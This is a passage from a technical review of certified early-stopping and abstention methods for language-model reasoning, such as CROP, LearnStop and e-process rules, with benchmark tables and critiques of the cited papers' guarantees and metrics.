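The last column matters more to a user. On Omni-MATH, about a quarter of the answers shown are wrong, because the 6.5% limit applies to errors as a share of all problems, including the many on which the system abstains. Chen and Li also tried to certify the error rate among shown answers with Learn then Test, but only three of 72 attempts on Omni-MATH succeeded, all at a limit of 30%.

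Separate stages generally did better than penalties, even after every competing model was calibrated the same way. At the 4,000-token limit, Tail-CRC had a larger difference between right and wrong answers in all 12 comparisons with penalty-trained models, though its advantage on Omni-MATH was small and uncertain. At 8,000 tokens on Omni-MATH, the calibrated model trained with the full penalty kept four points more right answers than Tail-CRC. A model that solves more problems overall may not give the best results when it shows only a small set of its answers.

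The new score's results on DAPO are also less independent than those on Omni-MATH, because Chen and Li had already examined the DAPO problems. They first registered a test of the final-result score on DAPO, and turned to the new score after the 8B model missed its risk target with 7.5% wrong answers. The Omni-MATH study used fresh problems. At the 4,000-token limit in that study, a wrong answer had a higher doubt score than a right one 76% of the time with the new score and 63% with the final-result score.

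Tail-CRC abstains only after the model has finished, so withholding an answer saves no computation. The savings in computation come from the token limit. Generation with the trained 8B model and a 4,000-token limit was 2.2 times as fast as with the original model and an 8,000-token limit. But the original model, with the longer limit and no forcing, got 35.4% of DAPO problems right and only 0.8% wrong. Returning nothing when the model has not finished is already a cautious form of abstention, and it may be the better choice where mistakes do serious harm.

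### Moving a rule to another task

All these rules depend on how long the model needs to reason, which differs between tasks. In Wang and colleagues' tests, calibrating on shorter traces than those in use caused problems, especially for the lower threshold. A schedule that allows plenty of time for confidence to rise on an easy problem may end a hard one too soon. The upper threshold was less affected. The test risk stayed within the target when they moved between AIME and GPQA using the safety margin, though the size of that margin may partly explain this.

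When Dong and colleagues transferred the rules between tasks, the fixed budget and LearnStop each exceeded the 5% risk target in 18 of 44 pairs, mostly when the new task had longer traces. Without a change of task, neither rule's average risk exceeded 3.6%.

| Move | Pairs | Fixed budget over target | LearnStop over target |
|---|---|---|---|
| From shorter traces to longer ones | 22 | 17 | 16 |
| From longer traces to shorter ones | 22 | 1 | 2 |

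When calibrated on GSM8K and applied to MATH-500 with Qwen3-8B, the fixed budget lost 22.6% of the questions and LearnStop lost 21.6%. The worst loss for any pair was 50.8%. Transfers in the other direction were usually safe but wasteful. In those cases the fixed budget saved 6.7% on average, while a budget calibrated on the new task would have saved 24.3%. LearnStop treats each question separately, but this protected it no better than the fixed budget.

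Recalibration brought both rules back under the target in every pair, but it takes at least 59 labelled questions, or 72 if the developer certifies both kinds of rule together. With 50 questions, no rule passes and the model has to reason in full. With 200, the fixed budget saved 19.1% on average, and LearnStop, with its old classifier, saved 17.9%.

Chen and Li found the same pattern for abstention. With a threshold calibrated on DAPO, the smaller model showed every answer it finished on Omni-MATH, and 9.8% of all problems received a wrong answer at the 4,000-token limit. Recalibrating on 300 Omni-MATH problems reduced this to 3.7% without changing the model.

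A developer can't tell from the answers alone whether stopping early made the model miss a question it would otherwise have answered correctly. To check, someone has to let the model finish and compare both answers with the correct one. Dong and colleagues therefore recommend doing this regularly on a labelled sample of real questions.

### When a learned rule earns its cost

A learned rule is worth using when right answers settle at very different points in the reasoning and checking for them takes little compute. The mathematics tasks with the Qwen3 models met both conditions. On these tasks, LearnStop saved 10 to 17 points more than the fixed budget, and its accuracy was 2.4 to 2.9 points below full reasoning.

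Checking takes little compute if the software can reuse its stored calculations, but an outside provider may charge for re-reading the text at every check. For the question about Allen's age, stopping at 768 tokens meant re-reading some 3,300 tokens. If each re-read token costs a quarter as much as a written one, stopping early costs as much as writing about 1,630 tokens, more than the 1,065 that full reasoning takes.

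Dong and colleagues calculated the savings for Qwen3-32B under three prices:

| Price of re-reading a token, relative to writing one | GSM8K: fixed | GSM8K: LearnStop | MMLU-Pro: fixed | MMLU-Pro: LearnStop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 33.6% | 50.6% | 33.4% | 19.2% |
| 2.5% | 32.6% | 44.5% | 32.6% | 5.3% |
| 25% | 23.6% | 0% | 25.5% | 0% |

At the highest overhead per answer request, every certified version of LearnStop used more compute than full reasoning. Checking at two or four points instead of 14 can preserve some of LearnStop's advantage. A rule that reads the model's activations avoids the problem because it requests an answer only where it stops. At the highest overhead, a simple version saved 9.5% on MATH-500, against 7.1% for the fixed budget, but on MMLU-Pro it saved less than the fixed budget at both overheads tested.

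Re-reading matters much less for speed on a developer's own hardware. In a test with Qwen3-8B, response times fell in line with the number of tokens written. The fixed budget reduced the longest waits more than LearnStop did. On MMLU-Pro, nine out of ten responses arrived within 48 seconds with the fixed budget, 63 with LearnStop and 139 with full reasoning.

LearnStop needs labelled questions for training as well as for calibration. Where it beat the fixed budget, it took about 2,200 to 5,200 requests to save as much computation as generating the training data had used, not counting the work of finding the correct answers. Training on only 50 questions reduced this to between 330 and 1,480 requests, but LearnStop then lost more than half of its advantage in four of seven cases.

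If a developer can retrain the model, doing so may save more tokens than either rule. AdaptThink, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to reason less, used 56% fewer tokens on MATH-500 than the original model, with slightly higher accuracy. The best certified rule on the original model saved 25%. However, fine-tuning does not guarantee a limit on risk, and on MMLU-Pro AdaptThink lost 9.5% of the questions while saving less than the fixed budget.

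A fixed budget is the sensible first step, since it needs no training data and only one provisional answer. A developer who also has a learned rule can certify both on the same calibration questions, giving each half of δ, and use whichever saves more. In Dong and colleagues' tests, this came within four points of the better rule at all three prices, except on GPQA Diamond with Qwen3-32B. That task had only 99 calibration questions, so halving δ reduced the number of questions a rule could lose from one to none, and the saving fell from 19.2% to 7.6%.

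## Stopping at the first likely error

The stopping rules described so far allow mistakes in the reasoning as long as the early answer is right or settled. Other methods end the text at the first likely error. They are meant for reasoning that someone will reuse, for example by asking another model to finish it.

Cheung and colleagues give an example from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. James has 30 fire, 20 grass and 40 water cards, loses 8 water cards and buys 14 grass cards. The question is how likely a random card is to be a water card. The correct answer is 32/96, or 33%, but the model did not subtract the lost cards when it updated the total. Higher scores mean more doubt.

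| Step | Doubt score |
|---|---|
| 1. The total is 30 + 20 + 40 = 90 | 0.004 |
| 2. After the loss, 40 − 8 = 32 water cards | 0.000 |
| 3. After the purchase, the total is 90 + 14 = 104 | 0.473 |
| 4. There are still 32 water cards | 0.921 |
| 5. The chance is (32/104) × 100 | 0.043 |
| 6. This equals 30.77 | 0.023 |
| 7. Rounded, this is 31 | 0.004 |
| 8. The final answer is 31 | 0.000 |

The calibrated threshold λ was 0.156. A filter that applied this threshold to each step separately would delete steps 3 and 4 but keep the wrong final answer, which has a doubt score of zero. Cheung and colleagues' method, CROP (Conformal Reasoning Output Prefixes), keeps only the steps before the first score above λ, so it returns steps 1 and 2.

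### Why the loss is monotone

CROP fails on a trace if the opening steps it keeps include any that the labels mark as wrong. Conformal risk control requires this loss to move in only one direction as the threshold changes. If λ′ is higher than λ, every step that passes at λ also passes at λ′, so the opening run at λ′ contains the whole run at λ, including any error in it. A trace that fails at λ therefore also fails at λ′, which means the loss can only rise or stay the same as the threshold increases.

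Each calibration trace with an error therefore starts to fail at one value of λ, the highest score among the steps up to and including the first error. In the card problem, this value is 0.473. A trace without errors never fails. CROP chooses the highest λ that conformal risk control allows.

The GSM8K experiments used about 264 calibration traces, so at α = 0.05 CROP could keep an error in at most 12 of them. The labels only need to identify the first error in each trace, because later steps don't affect the breaking point.

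If CROP stops at a correct early step, calibration can miss a later error. For example, if a correct first step scores 0.70 and the first error scores 0.40, the breaking point is 0.70, because at any lower threshold CROP stops at the first step and never reaches the error. The guarantee still holds, but at those lower thresholds the user gets none of the trace.

### Six datasets

Cheung and colleagues tested CROP on six sets of solutions with labelled steps. They used 60% of each set to train the scores, 20% for calibration and 20% for testing. Their best scores used the process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, either alone or combined with other features. These are the results at α = 0.05 for the score that kept the most text, or nearly the most:

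| Dataset | Traces | Steps labelled wrong | Average share of steps kept | Traces with an error in the kept steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1,500 | 3.4% | 97.1% | 4.1% |
| PRM800K | 8,000 | 4.2% | 89.5% | 4.6% |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 7.3% | 81.7% | 5.1% |
| ProcessBench | 3,400 | 6.6% | 46.7% | 4.5% |
| Math-Shepherd | 10,000 | 47.6% | 28.1% | 5.1% |
| PRMBench | 5,000 | 15.9% | 21.8% | 5.0% |

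The failure rate stayed near the target everywhere, but the share of steps kept ranged from about a fifth to almost all. Much of this range comes from differences in how common errors are. Only about 8% of the Arithmetic traces contain an error, compared with 96% on PRMBench. CROP therefore has to catch just two in five of the Arithmetic traces with errors to reach the 5% target, and even random scores kept 62% of the steps there.

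The 5% limit applies to all traces taken together, including the correct ones, which can't fail. Among the Arithmetic and GSM8K traces that did contain an error, CROP kept the first error in 30% to 38% of cases, depending on where it appeared. If a user knows that a solution is wrong, the kept steps are therefore much less reliable than the 5% suggests. The failure rate also rose to 9.7% on traces with ten or more steps, and to 14.8% on GSM8K when the scores and threshold came from Arithmetic.

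A simpler method uses the same scores to keep either the whole trace or none of it. At α = 0.05, this method kept 95.8% of the steps on Arithmetic and 77.9% on GSM8K, and CROP kept between one and four percentage points more. At α = 0.025 on GSM8K, CROP had no reliable advantage.

### A better ranking can keep less text

Researchers often compare scores by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong step gets a higher doubt score than a randomly chosen right one. On GSM8K, the reward model combined with other features had an AUROC of 0.881 and kept 63.1% of the steps, while the reward model alone had an AUROC of 0.866 but kept 81.7%. On ProcessBench, the combination again had the higher AUROC but kept fewer steps, 42.4% compared with 46.7%.

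This is because AUROC does not depend on where in a trace a false alarm occurs. Suppose a correct trace has ten steps and one of them scores above the threshold. CROP keeps one step if the false alarm is at the second step and eight if it is at the ninth, but AUROC is the same in both cases.

Cheung and colleagues also prove that two scores with a perfect AUROC can keep different amounts of text. In their example, the first two steps are right and the third is wrong. One score gives the steps 0.7, 0.0 and 0.8, and the other gives them 0.0, 0.4 and 0.8. If the only thresholds are 0.5 and 0.9, calibration chooses 0.5, and CROP keeps no steps with the first score and two with the second. A threshold of 0.75 would keep both correct steps with either score, so the proof depends on the limited choice of thresholds.

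A coarse list of thresholds may also explain why a weaker score kept more steps in one experiment. On PRMBench, the reward model alone kept 4.8% of the steps, while a score based on surface features such as length and punctuation kept 16.2% despite its lower AUROC. The reward model's failure rate was 0.6%, far below the 5% target. The thresholds were 0.01 apart, so the next one up probably admitted too many errors.

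### Letting another model finish

Cheung and colleagues then gave the kept steps to four models and asked them to solve the problem. They compared this with giving the models the question alone, the full trace, or the full trace only when it passed as a whole. The table shows the share of correct final answers for CROP and for the best of these alternatives.

| Model | Arithmetic, best alternative | Arithmetic, CROP | GSM8K, best alternative | GSM8K, CROP |
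|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 83.4% | 88.7% | 88.8% | 88.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.8% | 92.4% | 86.3% | 87.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B | 78.8% | 85.0% | 84.9% | 87.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.5% | 89.4% | 74.6% | 73.9% |

CROP did better in five of the eight settings. The benefit depended on where it stopped. On traces that reached a wrong answer and contained a labelled error, when CROP stopped at or before the error, accuracy was 20 to 22 points higher than with the full trace and about six points higher than with the question alone. When CROP kept the error, accuracy was 20 points lower than with the question alone.

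Keeping correct steps can also lead a model to repeat the mistake that followed them. In one problem, Smendrick has 141 cards and Becca has 12 more, so Becca has 153. The original solution calculated 3 × 47 + 12 as 147. CROP removed that step and kept the 14 correct ones before it, but Llama made the same mistake again. When given only the question, Llama correctly answered 153. A Llama model had also written the original solutions, which may explain why Llama gained nothing from CROP.

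Part of the gain may come from a limit on output length, because a model that starts from correct intermediate results has less left to write. In all four examples that Cheung and colleagues print to show how CROP helps, the model that got only the question reached its limit of 160 or 192 tokens before finishing.

### Could CROP run live?

CROP works on finished traces, but whether it keeps step t depends only on the scores of steps 1 to t. If each score uses only the question and the text up to that step, the software can compute it as soon as the model completes the step, and end generation at the first score above λ. Stopping doesn't change the earlier text, so the user gets the same steps that CROP would have kept from the finished trace, with the same guarantee. The only text generated and then discarded is the rejected step, which the model has to write before the software can score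 it.

Not all of Cheung and colleagues' scores meet this condition. Their combined scores use the total length of the trace and each step's relative position in it, which are unknown until the trace is finished. On PRM800K, surface features of this kind reached an AUROC of 0.992 without a reward model, perhaps because they reveal where the trace ends. The reward model alone is more promising. Cheung and colleagues ran it once over each finished trace, but models of this type process text from left to right, so a step's score should not depend on later steps.

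Stopping during generation would save only a modest amount of computation where CROP works best. CROP keeps 82% of the steps on GSM8K, so live stopping could avoid at most 18% of them, and the traces it cut short would usually lack a final answer. Running a reward model with 7 billion parameters alongside the generating model would also offset some of the savings.

A live rule may also stop too late. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) points out that an inconsistency may first become visible after the step that caused it. The kept text then contains the mistake. CROP's calibration counts such cases as failures and lowers the threshold for every trace to compensate.

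Stopping too early becomes more likely the longer the model reasons correctly. *Where Does Reasoning Break?* (2026), which scores steps using a model's internal activations, gives a lower bound on the probability that the first score above a threshold belongs to the first error. The bound falls by a fixed amount for every correct step before that error. If this amount is 1 percentage point, the bound is 20 points lower for an error at step 21 than for one at step 1. The theorem doesn't require scores to stay high after the error, so it suits cases like the card problem, where the doubt score returned almost to zero after the mistake. Unlike CROP's guarantee, it assumes that the scores of correct steps rarely rise far above a common level.

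### A score for the whole graph

Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning, presented at ICML in 2026, is a method designed to stop during generation. Its lead author, Ting Wang, is not part of the team behind Conformal Thinking. The method represents reasoning as a dependency graph, as in coherent factuality. The graph grows as the model writes, and the method scores the whole graph after each addition.

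The scores of single steps come from the generating model, not from a separate validator. The model continues from the question and the step five more times, and the method calculates a frequency score like Mohri and Hashimoto's. A small neural network then reads the mean, spread, lowest and highest of these scores, along with numbers that describe the shape of the graph. Its training examples are partial graphs labelled according to whether they contain an error. The score of a partial graph U is

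S(U) = 1 − σ(f(U)) + c × (number of steps in U),

where f is the network's output and σ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. Wang and colleagues call f an uncertainty, but the formula measures doubt only if a higher f means fewer errors.

The network's doubt can fall when the model adds a convincing step. The size penalty c makes up for this if it is at least as large as the biggest drop in doubt per added step. Here are invented values for the museum problem, where step 3 is false and steps 4 and 5 rely on it, with c = 0.05:

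| Steps so far | Doubt | Score with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 1–2 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 1–3 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 1–4 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 1–5 | 0.60 | 0.85 |

The algorithm accepts a partial graph if its score is at most λ, and then adds the next step. At the first score above λ, it stops and returns the last graph it accepted. With λ = 0.50, it returns steps 1 and 2.

The penalty also implicitly limits how many steps the method can return. With c = 0.05 and λ = 0.50, the maximum is ten, even if the network rates every step as certainly correct.

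### No false steps, or no missing ones

Wang and colleagues calibrate the threshold for one of two targets. No-false coverage means the returned graph contains no false steps. No-miss coverage means it contains every true step, though it may also include false ones.

For no-false coverage, they take each calibration answer that contains an error and record the score at which the first false step enters the graph, which is 0.60 in the museum example. The threshold is a low quantile of these scores. With 99 such answers and α = 0.1, the threshold should be the tenth smallest score, so that a new answer's first bad graph passes only 10% of the time. The main text correctly uses the α-quantile, but the printed proof has "largest" instead of "smallest", which would let 90% of such graphs pass.

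For no-miss coverage, the method records the score of the smallest graph that contains all the true steps (0.40 in the museum example) and uses a high quantile of these scores. Returning nothing always satisfies the no-false target, and never stopping always satisfies the no-miss target.

The theorems for both targets assume that the score never falls, but no-false coverage doesn't need this assumption. The algorithm has to accept every graph on the way to its output, so it can return a false step only if it accepted the first graph that contained one, and calibration limits how often that happens. No-miss coverage does need the assumption, because otherwise the algorithm could stop at a temporary peak in the score and never reach the remaining true steps.

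| Dataset | α | No-false coverage | Steps kept | No-miss coverage | Steps removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.05 | 94.3% | 21.7% | 94.7% | 3.4% |
| MATH | 0.10 | 90.8% | 34.8% | 89.4% | 6.6% |
| GSM8K | 0.05 | 95.3% | 18.1% | 94.5% | 2.2% |
| GSM8K | 0.10 | 92.1% | 26.9% | 90.2% | 4.1% |
| Question answering | 0.05 | 94.8% | 13.9% | 95.7% | 6.3% |
| Question answering | 0.10 | 89.9% | 25.3% | 90.0% | 10.3% |

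Coverage was close to the target in every case. But ruling out false steps meant discarding about two thirds or more of the reasoning, while keeping all the true steps meant removing almost nothing. At α = 0.1, the no-miss version left an average of about 0.5 false steps per answer.

The no-false rule should be stricter than CROP because it applies the limit α only to answers that contain an error. Its failure rate over all answers should therefore be below α, but the measured rates were close to α, which suggests that nearly all the test answers contained an error.

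Wang and colleagues report that their learned score performed best throughout, but on MATH this depends on how they count a miss. They count coverage as a miss only if it falls more than one point below the target. At α = 0.05, where the target is 95%, using the highest doubt score of any single step kept 32.9% of the reasoning with 93.8% coverage, which they count as a miss. The learned score kept 21.7% with 94.3% coverage. This half-point difference in coverage means little, because the standard deviation across splits was seven or eight points. On the other two datasets, the learned score kept more of the reasoning.

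### Replayed answers and a borrowed penalty

To test coverage, Wang and colleagues took existing answers with labelled claims and calculated where the rule would have stopped. This test is valid if the scores would be the same during live generation. However, a language model draws the graph from the complete list of claims. It might draw the arrows between early steps differently without seeing the later ones, and the live scores would then differ from the calibrated ones. This matters less for simple problems. In 45 of 50 GSM8K solutions checked, each step relied only on the one before. For these, the method returns an opening run of steps, as CROP does.

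The size penalty is a more direct problem for the proof, which treats c as fixed in advance. Wang and colleagues set c to a high quantile of the drops in the calibration data, then used the same data to choose the threshold. *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection* (2024) explains that choosing a setting on the calibration data breaks exchangeability. Choosing a single number this way may do little harm, but the exact guarantee no longer applies. Estimating c on the separate data used to train the network would have avoided this problem. With a high quantile, some answers' scores can also still fall, which affects the no-miss guarantee.

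### What the 18.77% measures

Wang and colleagues state in their introduction that the method improves reasoning accuracy by 18.77% on average. This figure is the share of wrong answers that the method corrected minus the share of right answers that it made wrong, averaged over six tests. It is not a gain in accuracy or a lead over post-hoc filtering of finished answers, which averaged −46.3% on the same measure.

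Subtracting these shares can be misleading, because they refer to different groups of answers. The reported percentages match whole numbers of answers, which makes it possible to work out how many were right:

| Test | Questions | Right originally | After post-hoc filtering | With the new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 500 | 257 | 106 | 320 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 50 | 23 | 23 | 29 |
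| GSM8K, DeepSeek 1.5B | 50 | 33 | 10 | 28 |
| MATH, Llama-3.1-8B | 50 | 26 | 8 | 30 |
| MATH, Qwen3-4B | 50 | 9 | 7 | 25 |
| MATH, DeepSeek 1.5B | 50 | 38 | 20 | 39 |

For DeepSeek on GSM8K, the method corrected 10 of 17 wrong answers and made 15 of 33 right answers wrong. This counts as a gain of 13.4% in the paper, although the number of right answers fell from 33 to 28. Across the six tests, the share of right answers rose by about nine percentage points on average.

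The starting accuracies are also low. Qwen3-4B got only nine of 50 MATH problems (18%) right, while the slightly larger Qwen3-8B solved 92% of MATH-500 in Dong and colleagues' tests. The procedure that generated the original answers triggered extra rethinking at random, which may have lowered their quality.

More importantly, when the score crossed the threshold in these tests, the model rewrote the current step and continued instead of stopping. In a summary for general readers, Wang and colleagues describe the aim as knowing when to "stop and rethink". Rewriting is a form of steering. The coverage theorems describe a system that returns its last accepted graph, so they don't apply to answers written after a correction.

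Rewriting also helps explain why the method used only 1% to 8% fewer tokens than the post-hoc version. It makes the comparison with post-hoc filtering uneven, since rewriting can replace a bad step and filtering can only delete it. When Rubin-Toles and colleagues let a model complete its filtered solutions, it made fewer errors than in its first attempts.

### An e-process for a single answer

*Anytime-Valid Answer Sufficiency Certificates for LLM Generation via Sequential Information Lift* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) uses an e-process instead of a conformal threshold. An e-process is a measure of evidence that stays valid even when it is checked constantly. The method runs it within a single answer and updates it at every token.

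The evidence comes from comparing the model with a deliberately weakened version of itself, called a skeleton, such as the same model without the retrieved documents or worked examples. If the full model gives the next token a probability of 0.8 and the skeleton gives it 0.2, the information lift is ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. Negative values count as zero. The running total grows when the lift is higher than its recent average, and generation stops when the total reaches a limit. The first limit is 16.4 at δ = 0.1, where δ is the permitted chance of stopping too soon, over the randomness of a single generation.

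In the experiments, an answer is sufficient if it matches the one the model gives at full length and the text ends at a sentence boundary. This is close to Thought Calibration's consistency criterion. The theorem, however, concerns how far the lift exceeds its expected value. Shihab and colleagues say the two definitions align but don't derive one from the other.

A deeper problem is that the theorem's conditions can't have held in the tests. For any positive ε, the theorem limits the probability of stopping while the excess lift is below ε to at most δ. If ε is larger than any excess the answer could reach, this is the probability of stopping at all. Taken literally, the theorem therefore means that at δ = 0.1 the rule ends at most 10% of answers, but only 1.4% to 2.4% of answers in the tests timed out. One likely reason the conditions failed is that the running average starts at zero and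 takes time to catch up, so ordinary lift looks like an excess at first.

The evidence that premature stops are controlled is therefore experimental. On GSM8K, 8.3% of stops were premature, below the 10% target, but this depended on safety factors tuned on held-out data. Without them, the rate was 12.4% on GSM8K and between 11.2% and 14.7% across the six benchmarks.

The rule shortened GSM8K answers from a fixed 150 tokens to an average of 84, but increased computation by 12%. These answers are much shorter than a reasoning model's traces.

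Sufficient answers can also be wrong. Depending on the benchmark, 13.2% to 22.7% of all answers had high lift but were incorrect. In one case, the model stopped after generating the claim that cracking knuckles causes arthritis. The lift was high because the full model was much more confident in this misconception than the skeleton was. On three of the benchmarks, requiring the answer to pass a simple check, such as a calculator for arithmetic, reduced the share of confident wrong answers from 18.5% to 10.9%.

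*Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) makes a more limited claim for a similar rule. The rule tests whether a signal computed from the trace drifts systematically, and limits the chance of a false alarm when it doesn't. The paper states that this doesn't limit the chance of a wrong early answer, and recommends adding a calibration step where that risk matters.

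Sadhuka and colleagues use labelled runs to estimate how likely a sequence of verifier scores is in unsuccessful runs compared with successful ones. They test the hypothesis that the current run will succeed, and the evidence against it grows as the run's scores look more like those of failed runs. A false alarm therefore means stopping a run that would have succeeded. Because the likelihoods are estimates, the textbook threshold of 1/α is not exact, so they certify their threshold on labelled successful runs.
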